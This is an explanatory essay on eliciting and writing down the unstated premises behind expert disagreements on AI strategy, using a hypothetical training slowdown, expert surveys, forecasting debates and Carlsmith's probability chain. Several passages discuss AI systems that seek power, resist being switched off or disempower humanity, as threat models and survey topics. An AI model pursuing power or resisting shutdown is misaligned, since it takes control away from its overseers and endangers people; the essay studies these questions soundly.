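# Making the unstated assumptions behind expert positions on AI strategy explicit

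## What an implicit model is and why experts leave it unstated

AI strategy is the study of what developers, governments and others should do about increasingly capable AI systems: how fast to build them, who should have access to them, what rules to set and how to enforce the rules. Its experts come from machine learning, economics, law, security studies and philosophy, and they disagree widely. In articles and interviews, they mostly give a conclusion and a few reasons for it. But the conclusion also depends on many beliefs they do not mention, so two experts can argue for years without finding out which of those beliefs they disagree on.

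Take a claim that fits on one line: leading AI developers should agree to slow frontier training for a year. (Frontier training is the training of the most capable general-purpose models, which few companies can afford.) For this to be good advice, something like the following has to be true:

- Developers outside the agreement, at home or abroad, would not use the year to catch up, or it would do little harm if they did.
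- Safety researchers would learn something in that year that they would otherwise learn too late. They would also have to learn it from existing models, because a slowdown delays the newer models they might want to study.
- Someone could tell whether a developer was keeping to the agreement, and a developer that broke it would lose more than it gained.
- There is some outcome bad enough to call a catastrophe, and the slowdown makes it less likely by enough to justify a year's delay in whatever good the new models would do.

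The last item leaves the most unstated, because a catastrophe could mean human extinction, a million deaths, or a government that nobody can ever remove from power. Which of these a person has in mind will change how much they think a slowdown helps and what kind of safety research counts as useful. Opponents of a slowdown need their own list, since "developers should not slow down" also rests on beliefs about rivals, research and enforcement.

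### The basic terms

Each item on such a list is a premise, a belief that supports a conclusion, whether or not anyone states it. Premises can be facts, definitions, values or causal claims. A causal claim is about what influences what, for example that slower training gives safety researchers more time.

A person's implicit model is the set of unstated beliefs about causes, facts, definitions and values that their conclusion depends on. An explicit model consists of the same beliefs, written down so that another person can inspect them, change them and recompute the conclusion. Readers can inspect a paragraph of reasons, but to recompute the conclusion they have to replace one premise and work out what else changes. That requires some account of how the premises combine, and usually of how probable each one is.

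Most of the probabilities in such a model are conditional. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Write $C$ for "a catastrophe happens" and $S$ for "the developers agree to slow down". Then

$$P(C \mid S) = \frac{P(C \text{ and } S)}{P(S)},$$

provided that $P(S)$ is above zero. Someone who favours the slowdown might be expected to think that $P(C \mid S)$ is lower than $P(C \mid \text{not } S)$. But this is not quite the same as the causal claim that slowing down prevents catastrophes. Developers might agree to slow down only after an alarming accident, in which case the futures with an agreement are the more dangerous ones to begin with, and $P(C \mid S)$ could be the higher of the two even if the agreement helps. An interviewer who wants the causal claim has to ask about a slowdown with everything else held as it is.

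Elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing beliefs or probabilities out of a person. Unlike in a conversation, the interviewer decides beforehand what to ask and how to record the answers, so that someone else could repeat the exercise.

### Everyone who makes a projection has a model

*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic, a war or a migration would unfold is running a model. Joshua Epstein builds computer simulations of epidemics and societies, and his favourite reply to people who ask why anyone should model is "You are a modeler." The model is usually implicit, meaning that its assumptions are hidden and nobody has checked whether they are consistent, worked out what follows from them or compared them with data. Epstein's argument also answers the common objection that the future of AI is too uncertain to model, because it implies that anyone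 who imagines that future is already using a model and can choose only whether to write it down.

When critics ask whether he can validate his model, Epstein asks whether they can validate theirs. His is at least written down, so he can in principle calibrate it to data. Other people can replicate its results, specialists from several fields can contribute what they know, and users can run it over a wide range of inputs to see which uncertainties matter most. He thinks policy still requires judgement. He also thinks a model can be worth having even if it predicts nothing. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes, but no one can use it to predict the date of the next one. A written model of a training slowdown could likewise be useful to people who do not trust the final probability it yields.

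Epstein seems right that every position on AI strategy relies on a model, since it is hard to see how a person could recommend or oppose a slowdown without some view of what would happen next. But an expert may not already have a complete model in mind. They may have picked up a conclusion from trusted colleagues, or from a general impression of how things are going, and put the reasons together only when somebody asked. In that case, elicitation partly creates the model it records. How often this happens is a question for psychologists, who have also studied why experts leave so much unstated.

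### Why experts leave premises out

People may have poor access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly cause such a judgement, not by remembering how they made it. In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when the interviewers asked about it directly.

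The same article describes a less famous but more informative experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five things, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then said how much each item had influenced them. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the real influences for ratings of her intelligence, but −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for her sympathy and 0.11 for her flexibility. Other people, who had never seen the file and only guessed how such facts would affect someone, gave much the same answers and were about as accurate. Both groups seem to have drawn on common knowledge, which is correct about how academic records affect judgments of intelligence.

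Professionals did somewhat better. Nisbett and Wilson cite a review of studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated how much weight they gave to various indicators, and researchers compared the answers with weights inferred from the professionals' actual judgements. There were serious discrepancies, but nearly every comparison also showed some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the correspondence to training, because these professions teach explicit rules for weighing the indicators and their members can remember the rules.

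There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they admit that their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings case, objects that the experiment concerns the psychological causes of a decision, whereas introspection is properly about the decision process itself.

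However, newer evidence suggests that people can often report how they weigh the attributes of a choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, that differed on nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Strangers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned money for guessing the weights accurately, were less accurate than the person. A panel of 147 decision scientists had expected a correlation of only 0.44 for the homes.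 Participants were less able to report how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues showed participants every relevant attribute on the screen and told them at the start to notice how they were choosing. In the stockings experiment, choices were influenced by something no shopper would think of as a reason. By analogy, an expert asked "how much does your view depend on rivals catching up?" may well give a good answer, but she is less likely to volunteer that the first forecast she ever read still influences her own. Nobody in either experiment was forecasting the effects of a policy, though, so the analogy is a guess.

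Experts also omit things because their skill has become automatic. After years of practice, people perform the basic elements of a task largely without conscious attention, and they leave those elements out when they describe it. Most measurements of this omission come from surgery, where training relies heavily on experts describing what they do (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*). For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers and were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then interviewed them using cognitive task analysis, a method that takes an expert through a task step by step with probing questions, and used the answers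 to draw up a 26-step checklist and a list of decision points.

| | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The sample is tiny, one analyst did all the interviews, and there was no independent standard for a complete description. But the checklist came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so once someone asked the right questions, they could between them put into words what their teaching had left out.

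*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) shows more clearly how far the questions help. It covers three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. This time, interviews with three other surgeons contributed to the standard. The experts left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions when they taught. In the later interviews, they described 44% of the full list of 46 items unprompted and 66% with prompting. That is a large gain, but about a third of the list was still missing after a structured interview, even though this was a short physical procedure on which the profession broadly agrees.

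Research is closer to what a strategist does. In *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, Feldon (2007) studied people at different levels of expertise as they designed research and evaluated the results. They described their general strategy clearly but omitted at least 48% of the steps they had taken. In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, Feldon (2010) found that researchers' explanations of their own problem-solving were largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more frequent when the thinking was more abstract, such as when a researcher was building a mental model or assessing a situation. Almost all of the thinking behind a view on AI strategy is this abstract.

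So far the assumption has been that the missing knowledge exists. Sometimes it does not, because people overestimate how well they understand things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and rated themselves again. Their ratings dropped. The overconfidence was much stronger for explanations of how things work than for facts, procedures or stories, so general boastfulness does not account for it. Rozenblit and Keil called it the illusion of explanatory depth. (Whether a person who loses confidence in this way also changes their opinion of a policy is a separate question, which other experimenters have tested.)

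An expert on AI could be in the same position about a slowdown. She may have a clear sense that a year's delay would reduce the danger, but never have had to write out which research would get done, who would use the results, and what they would then do differently. An interviewer who asks for those steps may find that she has no belief about some of them, though everyone, including her, had assumed she did. That absence is worth recording. It would be a mistake to press her until she makes something up, and the experiments on introspection give some reason to think that most people would do so if pressed.

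Finally, some premises seem too obvious to state. Logicians call an argument with a missing premise an enthymeme. Nearly all ordinary arguments are enthymemes, because spelling out everything would be tedious for listeners, and speakers trust them to fill in the rest. This works well among people who share a background, but when a listener fills the gap with a different belief, neither side notices the misunderstanding. The surgeons' table contains a mild case, in which a teacher who says what to do but not how assumes that the learner knows how.

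Premises about things not happening are the easiest to miss in this way. A forecast for the coming year may depend on no war cutting off the supply of advanced chips. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook such non-events when explaining their judgements, because something that did not occur rarely comes to mind as a cause.

### Why AI strategy makes this worse

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people would describe the basis of their judgements accurately when their profession specifies which considerations should count, especially if they get regular feedback on whether they follow the rules. A mechanic diagnosing ignition trouble has such rules and feedback, but AI strategists have no accepted rule for how much weight to give rivals' behaviour in a decision about training, and few outcomes from which to learn one. Leading developers have never slowed frontier training together for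 a year, for example. People reason instead from arms control, nuclear power or earlier pauses in biology, and the choice of comparison is itself a premise that often goes unstated. Researchers who studied surgeons could replay the video and ask about a particular hand movement, but a strategist's reasoning leaves little record beyond the conclusion and what she says about it.

The field also draws on several disciplines, each covering a different part of the problem. Singell, in *A Theory of Causal Explanations in Organizations*, explains how a division of labour can give people different causal models of the same events. In her example, a computer manufacturer chooses a large screen, which limits the battery and the processor, and the computer sells badly. The product manager saw these choices being made and traces the poor sales to the screen. The sales manager mainly sees what happens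 near the point of sale and blames the slow processor. Singell expects this split when the factors depend strongly on one another and the original cause is several steps removed from the result. If everyone can see the original cause, or if the factors are independent, people should reach the same explanation even though their work is divided.

This theory has a formal model behind it, but Singell does not test it on data. Still, AI strategy seems to fit the conditions for a split. The path from a decision about training to a catastrophe is long, and its steps affect one another. An engineer knows about what new models can do, a lawyer about what an agreement can bind companies to, and a China specialist about how a foreign government would respond. Each has to fill in the rest of the path from general knowledge, and may not notice which parts they filled in that way.

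Experts also use the same words to mean different things. "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, can mean a system that matches an average person at most mental tasks, one that outperforms experts in every field, or one that could replace most remote workers. People who expect exactly the same machines can therefore give dates for AGI that differ by years. The meaning of "safe" varies even more. A developer may call a model safe because it refuses to give dangerous instructions, a security specialist because nobody can steal it, and a safety researcher because it will not act against its developers' intentions. A model could be safe in any one of these senses and not in the others. Speakers seldom state which definition they are using because they assume it is simply what the word means.

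### Experts A and B

The following sections apply each step of the method to a disagreement between two experts. The experts and every detail about them, including the probabilities they will later give, are invented. They disagree about the one-line claim from the beginning, that leading AI developers should agree to slow frontier training for a year. Expert A thinks they should, and expert B thinks they should not. Both know the field, argue in good faith, and have read much the same papers. When asked why, each gives only two or three reasons. A listener could not tell from those reasons whether A and B expect different things to happen, want different things, or mean different things by "slow" and "catastrophe".

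## Finding out what kind of disagreement it is

A and B could disagree about almost any of the premises behind a slowdown. It helps to know what kind of premise divides them before modeling their views, because evidence that would settle one kind of dispute is useless in another. For example, if A and B mean different things by "slow", better data on chip production will not bring them closer to agreement.

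### Five kinds of premise

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, sort the premises they find in podcast interviews about AI into present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The table gives a question for recognising each kind and a remedy. (A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.)

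| Kind of premise | Test question | Example from AI governance | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Could someone settle this today by checking records or measuring something? | How many advanced chips do Chinese developers have? | Collect data |
| Forecast | Can both sides name an event and a date that would settle it? | Will an open-weight model match the best closed one by the end of 2027? | Write down the event and the date, then wait |
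| Cause | If only this one thing changed, would the result be different? | Would licences for frontier training reduce accidents, or just move the training abroad? | Research |
| Definition | Would they still disagree if neither could use the disputed word? | Is a model "open" if its developer publishes the weights but not the training data? | Translation |
| Value | Would they still choose differently if they agreed on everything that would follow from each option? | How long a delay in new medicines is worth a given cut in the risk of catastrophe? | Negotiation |

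Forecasts and causal claims are easy to confuse because both can be about the future. Suppose developers slow down for a year and no serious accident follows. This settles any forecast about whether there would be an accident. But A could credit the slowdown while B replies that there would have been no accident anyway, and waiting another year would not show who is right. They would need research into how such accidents happen. Waiting also doesn't help if the event would come too late to inform the decision, and nobody can wait to see whether humanity goes extinct. In those cases, the two sides have to find an earlier event on which their forecasts differ.

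Disagreements about definitions are usually the easiest to resolve, because each person can replace the word with a description of what they mean. But when the word is in a law, its definition determines whom the law covers. Two people who understand each other may still argue over what counts as a "frontier model", because they disagree about whether regulating small developers would do any good.

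An interviewer should probably ask about definitions first, since the other questions only make sense if both people use the words in the same way. Most disputes contain several kinds of premise, and some differences depend on others. If B thinks an agreement would collapse only because B thinks inspectors cannot detect a large training run, the two should start with what inspectors can detect today.

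### How unstated premises create disagreement and hide it

Unstated premises create disagreement when listeners fill them in differently. If one listener hears "slow frontier training for a year" and assumes that Chinese developers would also slow down, while another assumes they would continue at full speed, the two are judging different proposals.

People may also have seen different parts of the same process, like the two managers in Singell's example of the computer that sold badly. Her formal model shows when this leads them to different explanations and when to the same wrong one.

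Pressure from rivals ($X$) can lead to hurried testing ($Y$), which can lead to an accident ($Z$). In Singell's model, an effect never happens without its cause, and each cause produces its effect with probability $s$. She also gives $X$ probability $s$, so $P(Y) = s^2$. Causes therefore happen more often than their effects, and people use this as a rule, taking whichever of two related things they see more often to be the cause.

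But nobody sees the whole chain at once. At any moment, a person is looking either at the first link ($X$ and $Y$) or at the second ($Y$ and $Z$). Hurried testing belongs to both links, so people see it whenever it happens. They see pressure from rivals only during the share of time, $a$, that they spend on the first link. They therefore see $X$ with frequency $as$ and $Y$ with frequency $s^2$, and they correctly identify $X$ as the cause only if

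$$as > s^2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad a > s.$$

Suppose an executive spends 80% of her time on the first link and an accident investigator spends 20%. If $s$ is 0.1, both correctly trace the accident to pressure from rivals. If $s$ is 0.7, they disagree, because the executive is still right but the investigator blames hurried testing. If $s$ is 0.9, both wrongly blame hurried testing. People who divide their time equally between the links also agree on the wrong cause whenever $s$ is above 0.5. If pressure from rivals instead caused hurried testing and accidents separately, everyone would see that pressure most often, and they would all be right.

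Agreement among experts with the same partial view is therefore weak evidence that they are correct. Singell regards disagreement as useful in such cases, because it means somebody may have the right explanation. However, her model assumes that people infer causes by counting what they see, and AI strategists have few repeated events to count. The safest lesson is that an interviewer should ask each expert which parts of the process they know first-hand.

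Unstated premises can also hide a disagreement. Suppose two people support the slowdown. One thinks that dangerous systems are close and that safety researchers need time. The other thinks that AI is overrated and wants the money spent on something else. They can campaign together, but if safety researchers then report good progress, only the first will want to resume training. Vague wording can hide a disagreement too. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that humanity needs a way of living with AI in which people keep "meaningful agency". Almost everyone could agree to that and still have very different arrangements in mind.

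### A survey of AI experts

A survey of 111 people who work on AI gives some evidence on which premises divide them (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). (P(doom) is slang for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale and reported how well they knew various terms from machine learning and AI safety.

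The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs will be tools without their own goals also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They also wanted developers to build AGI sooner. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People in the other cluster, who held the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

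These clusters come from correlations between answers, so they don't necessarily correspond to two camps of people. A single scale from relaxed to worried would produce similar correlations. Indeed, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

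Most of the statements in the clusters are forecasts or causal claims, though whether an AI is a "tool" is partly a matter of definition. The statement most obviously about values, that we should care about the welfare of some AIs, correlated only weakly with the others. This suggests that the two views differ mainly in what people expect AI to do. But Field used only nine statements, and none covered, for example, how participants weigh future generations against people alive today.

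Field also found that many participants did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. For instance, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research.

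That is possible, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. When Field gave each participant one of four short passages to read, including an explanation of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, their views barely changed. One short passage is a weak test, but the result does not support the theory.

Recruitment is a bigger problem. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About 10% responded, and only 87 reached the final third of the survey. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey, so they had probably read and discussed much the same material. They made up only 9% of the sample, and every average reported for them is a multiple of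 one-seventh, so the averages probably come from seven people. Their average agreement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 among academics. That difference is large, but it is weak evidence about safety researchers elsewhere.

### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Two well-known groups who disagree about AI have explained their positions to each other, which a survey does not let respondents do. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. In the same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts gradual change.

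That July, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which both sides revised until they were satisfied. It lists 11 points of agreement.

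They first had to agree on a meaning for "strong AGI", which the essay defines as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. With this definition, both sides could accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would be far from normal if someone deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AIs behave in line with human values and expectations. Both expected AIs to match experts soon on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), but thought AIs might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They favoured independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they thought rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

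The remaining disagreement was over a forecast and some causal claims. The three *AI 2027* forecasters gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years. These forecasts rest on different causal claims about what happens when AIs automate AI research. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect progress to accelerate dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold it back. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". People can study what limits research, so the disagreement is not as hopeless as that word makes it sound.

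They predicted similar things for the next few years, so waiting would not have helped them much at first. A benchmark result that both expected cannot show which of them is right. They therefore planned to develop measurements that would show early on which future is coming.

The essay also contains some agreements that may not last. Both sides think that current AIs should not control critical systems. But the *AI 2027* side adds that it might make sense to give AIs important responsibilities later, after rigorous proof that they are safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing the work of controlling AI. Both sides also want more alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is one useful safeguard among several, but the *AI 2027* side considers it essential because they expect other controls to fail as AIs become superhuman. The two sides would therefore give different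 advice to a government that had to choose between funding alignment and funding other safeguards.

### Open-weight models

Developers of closed models keep the weights and offer the model through a service they can monitor. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot take them back or see what people do with them. Critics fear that criminals will use open models for scams, cyberattacks or biological weapons, while supporters expect more competition, research and transparency.

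Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that researchers have talked past each other because they analysed different parts of the problem. They propose asking about marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what would exist without them. An analyst would take six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
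2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. Different studies had covered different steps. Their closest example of opposite conclusions is in biosecurity, where two researchers can disagree even though the facts they cite can both be true. One can conclude that open language models are dangerous because they give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Another can conclude that the models are not dangerous because the same information is on the internet.

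Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful scams a day without language models, 120 if only closed models existed, and 125 if open models existed too. The risk of scams with open models is 125 a day, but the marginal risk is 25 compared with a world without language models and 5 compared with a world with only closed ones. Three analysts could report these three figures and disagree only about what "the risk" means. Once they settle that, a causal question remains. For biological weapons, the question is whether a lack of information is what stops attackers.

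The framework can lead to conclusions for or against openness. In their own preliminary analyses, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because defenders can use the same tools. But they found that open models added considerable risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models make these images much easier to produce and many of the models run on an ordinary phone or laptop.

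If a study is incomplete, the marginal risk could still be large even though nobody has yet shown that it is. Who should bear the burden of proof is a question of values, and some of the paper's authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models. The framework also leaves out how to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, so two people could complete all six steps together and still disagree about whether to release it.

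Developers were still publishing capable open-weight models in 2026, and the argument over them continues. The estimates from February 2024 are out of date because models have become much more capable. The low estimate for software vulnerabilities assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Anyone citing it now would need to check both assumptions and compare open models with today's closed ones.

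### Mistaking a causal dispute for a clash of values

The most common mistake in classifying a dispute is to call it a clash of values when the two sides mainly disagree about what would happen. Koçak and colleagues traced most differences over existential risk from AI to causal claims and forecasts. They report that an adversarial collaboration, in which opposing experts worked together for months, came to the same conclusion. Yet people often talk as if their opponents wanted something different, and Field notes that the online debate has descended into labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist".

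The error shows in how people describe the other side. A supporter of the slowdown says that opponents care only about profit, and an opponent says that supporters hate technology. Neither mentions what the other expects to happen. An interviewer can check by asking B whether B would support the slowdown if it had the effects that A expects. If B says yes, their values are close enough for this decision, and they should work on the causal claims. If B says no, and would refuse a year's delay even if it prevented a catastrophe, then research on safety or rivals won't change B's mind. The interviewer should also ask A whether A would oppose the slowdown if it had the effects that B expects.

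There is some evidence that mistaking one kind of disagreement for the other does harm. *Decoding cultural conflicts* (Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, 2023) asked people to judge short descriptions of conflicts over causes, values or both. If a company is considering a nursery for employees' children, for example, colleagues may disagree about whether it would make life easier for parents, which is a causal question, or about whether helping parents is fair to employees without children, which is a question of values. Participants expected more hostility and avoidance, and less chance of a resolution, when people differed over values than when they differed over causes. They were most pessimistic when people differed over both. The participants were judging other people's conflicts, and the experiment did not test what happens when someone mislabels a dispute. But if people think value conflicts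 are hopeless, they are likely to give up too early on a causal dispute that somebody has described as a value conflict.

People's values can also shape their beliefs about facts. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, cultural conflict affects policy mainly by leading people to disagree about the consequences of policies, such as whether the death penalty deters crime, rather than about the policies' goals. So B may believe that rivals would catch up partly out of dislike for regulation, even though the belief is a causal claim. The interviewer can ask what evidence would change B's mind. If B cannot think of any, the interviewer should still record the belief as causal, but note that new research may not change it.

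## Choosing a form for the model

Once A and B know what kinds of premise divide them, somebody has to write their beliefs down. The simplest form is a diagram of reasons, which takes an afternoon, and the most elaborate is a computer simulation, which can take months. The form determines which beliefs an expert has to state and which ones can't be recorded. For example, a diagram without dates can't include an expert's belief that rivals would need 18 months to catch up, so that belief may stay unstated even after a careful interview.

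### Maps of arguments and causes

An argument map is a diagram of statements, with lines that show which statements support or undermine which others. A map might put "developers should slow down for a year" at the top, "safety researchers would use the year well" below it as a reason, and the evidence for that reason below that. Objections go next to the statements they undermine. An argument map can hold any kind of premise, including definitions and values, so it suits an expert who is only starting to spell out a position. It also makes unsupported statements easy to spot, because nothing is below them.

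Argument maps usually have no numbers. Readers can see that a position rests on four reasons, but not how strong the reasons are or whether all four come from the same report. If someone refutes one of them, readers can't use the map to work out how much confidence in the position should fall.

A causal map is a diagram of factors joined by arrows that show what the expert thinks influences what. An arrow from "pressure from rivals" to "hurried testing" means more pressure leads to more hurried testing. A minus sign on an arrow means more of one factor leads to less of the other. The expert has to name the factors and decide which way each influence runs. Causal maps can contain loops. For example, hurried testing lets a developer release models sooner, which puts pressure on its rivals, who then hurry their own testing.

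But the pluses and minuses on a causal map don't show how large each effect is. A slowdown would give safety researchers more time, which lowers the risk, and give rivals a chance to catch up, which raises it. A and B could draw the same map and still disagree about the slowdown because they disagree about which effect is larger. The map also leaves out how long each effect takes and how bad a catastrophe would be.

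*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), by the AI safety researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, presents a diagram that mixes the two forms. They thought people had explained the various arguments for AI risk reasonably well, but not what would lead someone to favour one over another. Their diagram links 15 disputed hypotheses to the scenarios and research approaches that each one supports or counts against. One hypothesis is that AI capabilities will jump suddenly on the way to AGI. A jump would leave little time to correct mistakes, so someone who expects one has less reason to rely on fixing problems as they appear. Another is that a catastrophic failure would be very hard to recognise in advance. Someone who believes this has more reason to want something close to a proof that a system is safe.

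Cottier and Shah's diagram leaves out premises that seemed uncontroversial among safety researchers, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The omissions kept the diagram readable, but an outsider might dispute those premises. Cottier and Shah also warned that the arrows stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations", so nobody can calculate anything from them.

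Readers' comments on *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* show problems with arrows like these. One reader asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to people being outcompeted economically. One author replied that a few months had passed and, without detailed notes, they could not be certain of the original reason. The same author had left out another possible arrow because the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". In 2021, a different reader noticed more missing arrows, including one from the hypothesis that current machine learning will scale to AGI to the scenario with many powerful AIs. This reader had begun to rebuild the diagram as a network with probabilities, but stopped to ask whether anyone still used the diagram. Others pointed out that the diagram omitted the date of AGI, deliberate misuse, and how careful developers would be by default.

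A missing arrow in such a diagram could therefore mean that the authors saw no influence, saw a weak one, or ran out of room. Explaining each arrow and each surprising gap in one sentence would prevent most of this confusion and take very little effort.

### Multiplying probabilities along a chain

A chain of probabilities is the simplest form that produces a number. The expert lists steps $S_1, \dots, S_n$ that would together lead to an outcome and gives the probability of each step on the supposition that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability that they all happen is

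$$P(S_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } S_n) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(S_n \mid S_1, \dots, S_{n-1}).$$

This is an exact rule of probability. It does not assume that the steps are independent of one another.

The best-known chain in AI risk comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises about what will happen by 2070:

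| Premise | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
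| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called his numbers unstable. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that low estimates for the premises gave about 0.1% and high estimates gave about 40%. His central estimate varied from 1% to 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

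In May 2022, he wrote in a note added to the report that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the six premises, so readers cannot tell which of his beliefs had changed. Those figures would have been more useful than the new total to anyone who wants to argue with him.

The great advantage of a chain is that critics can replace one number and recalculate, but they also have to accept the list of steps. Unlike the other probabilities, the 95% for premise 6 contains a value judgement as well as a forecast, because whether losing power to AIs would be a catastrophe depends partly on what makes a future good.

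A chain also has no loops and very little timing. Carlsmith's report describes how accidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, which would make later accidents less likely. In the chain, all of that has to go into the single figures for premises 4 and 5. The only date is 2070. The chain also has no obvious place for a policy. A year's slowdown might delay the systems in premise 1, help researchers with the problem in premise 3, and change how well governments respond in premises 4 and 5. (Carlsmith says he is not assessing ways to reduce the risk.) To assess the slowdown with the chain, A would have to fill it in twice, with the slowdown and without it.

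Filling in a chain takes minutes, but working out which steps belong in it takes much longer. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on extracting such models automatically, Carlsmith spent months developing his by hand. Chains remain popular for more specific threats. For cyberattacks, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* proposes estimating how often attackers start a particular sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to take place, and how much harm would result.

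### Do long chains push estimates down?

Some critics think that splitting a claim into many steps makes people underestimate its probability. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith's report lists three ways it could happen, all easy to check with invented numbers.

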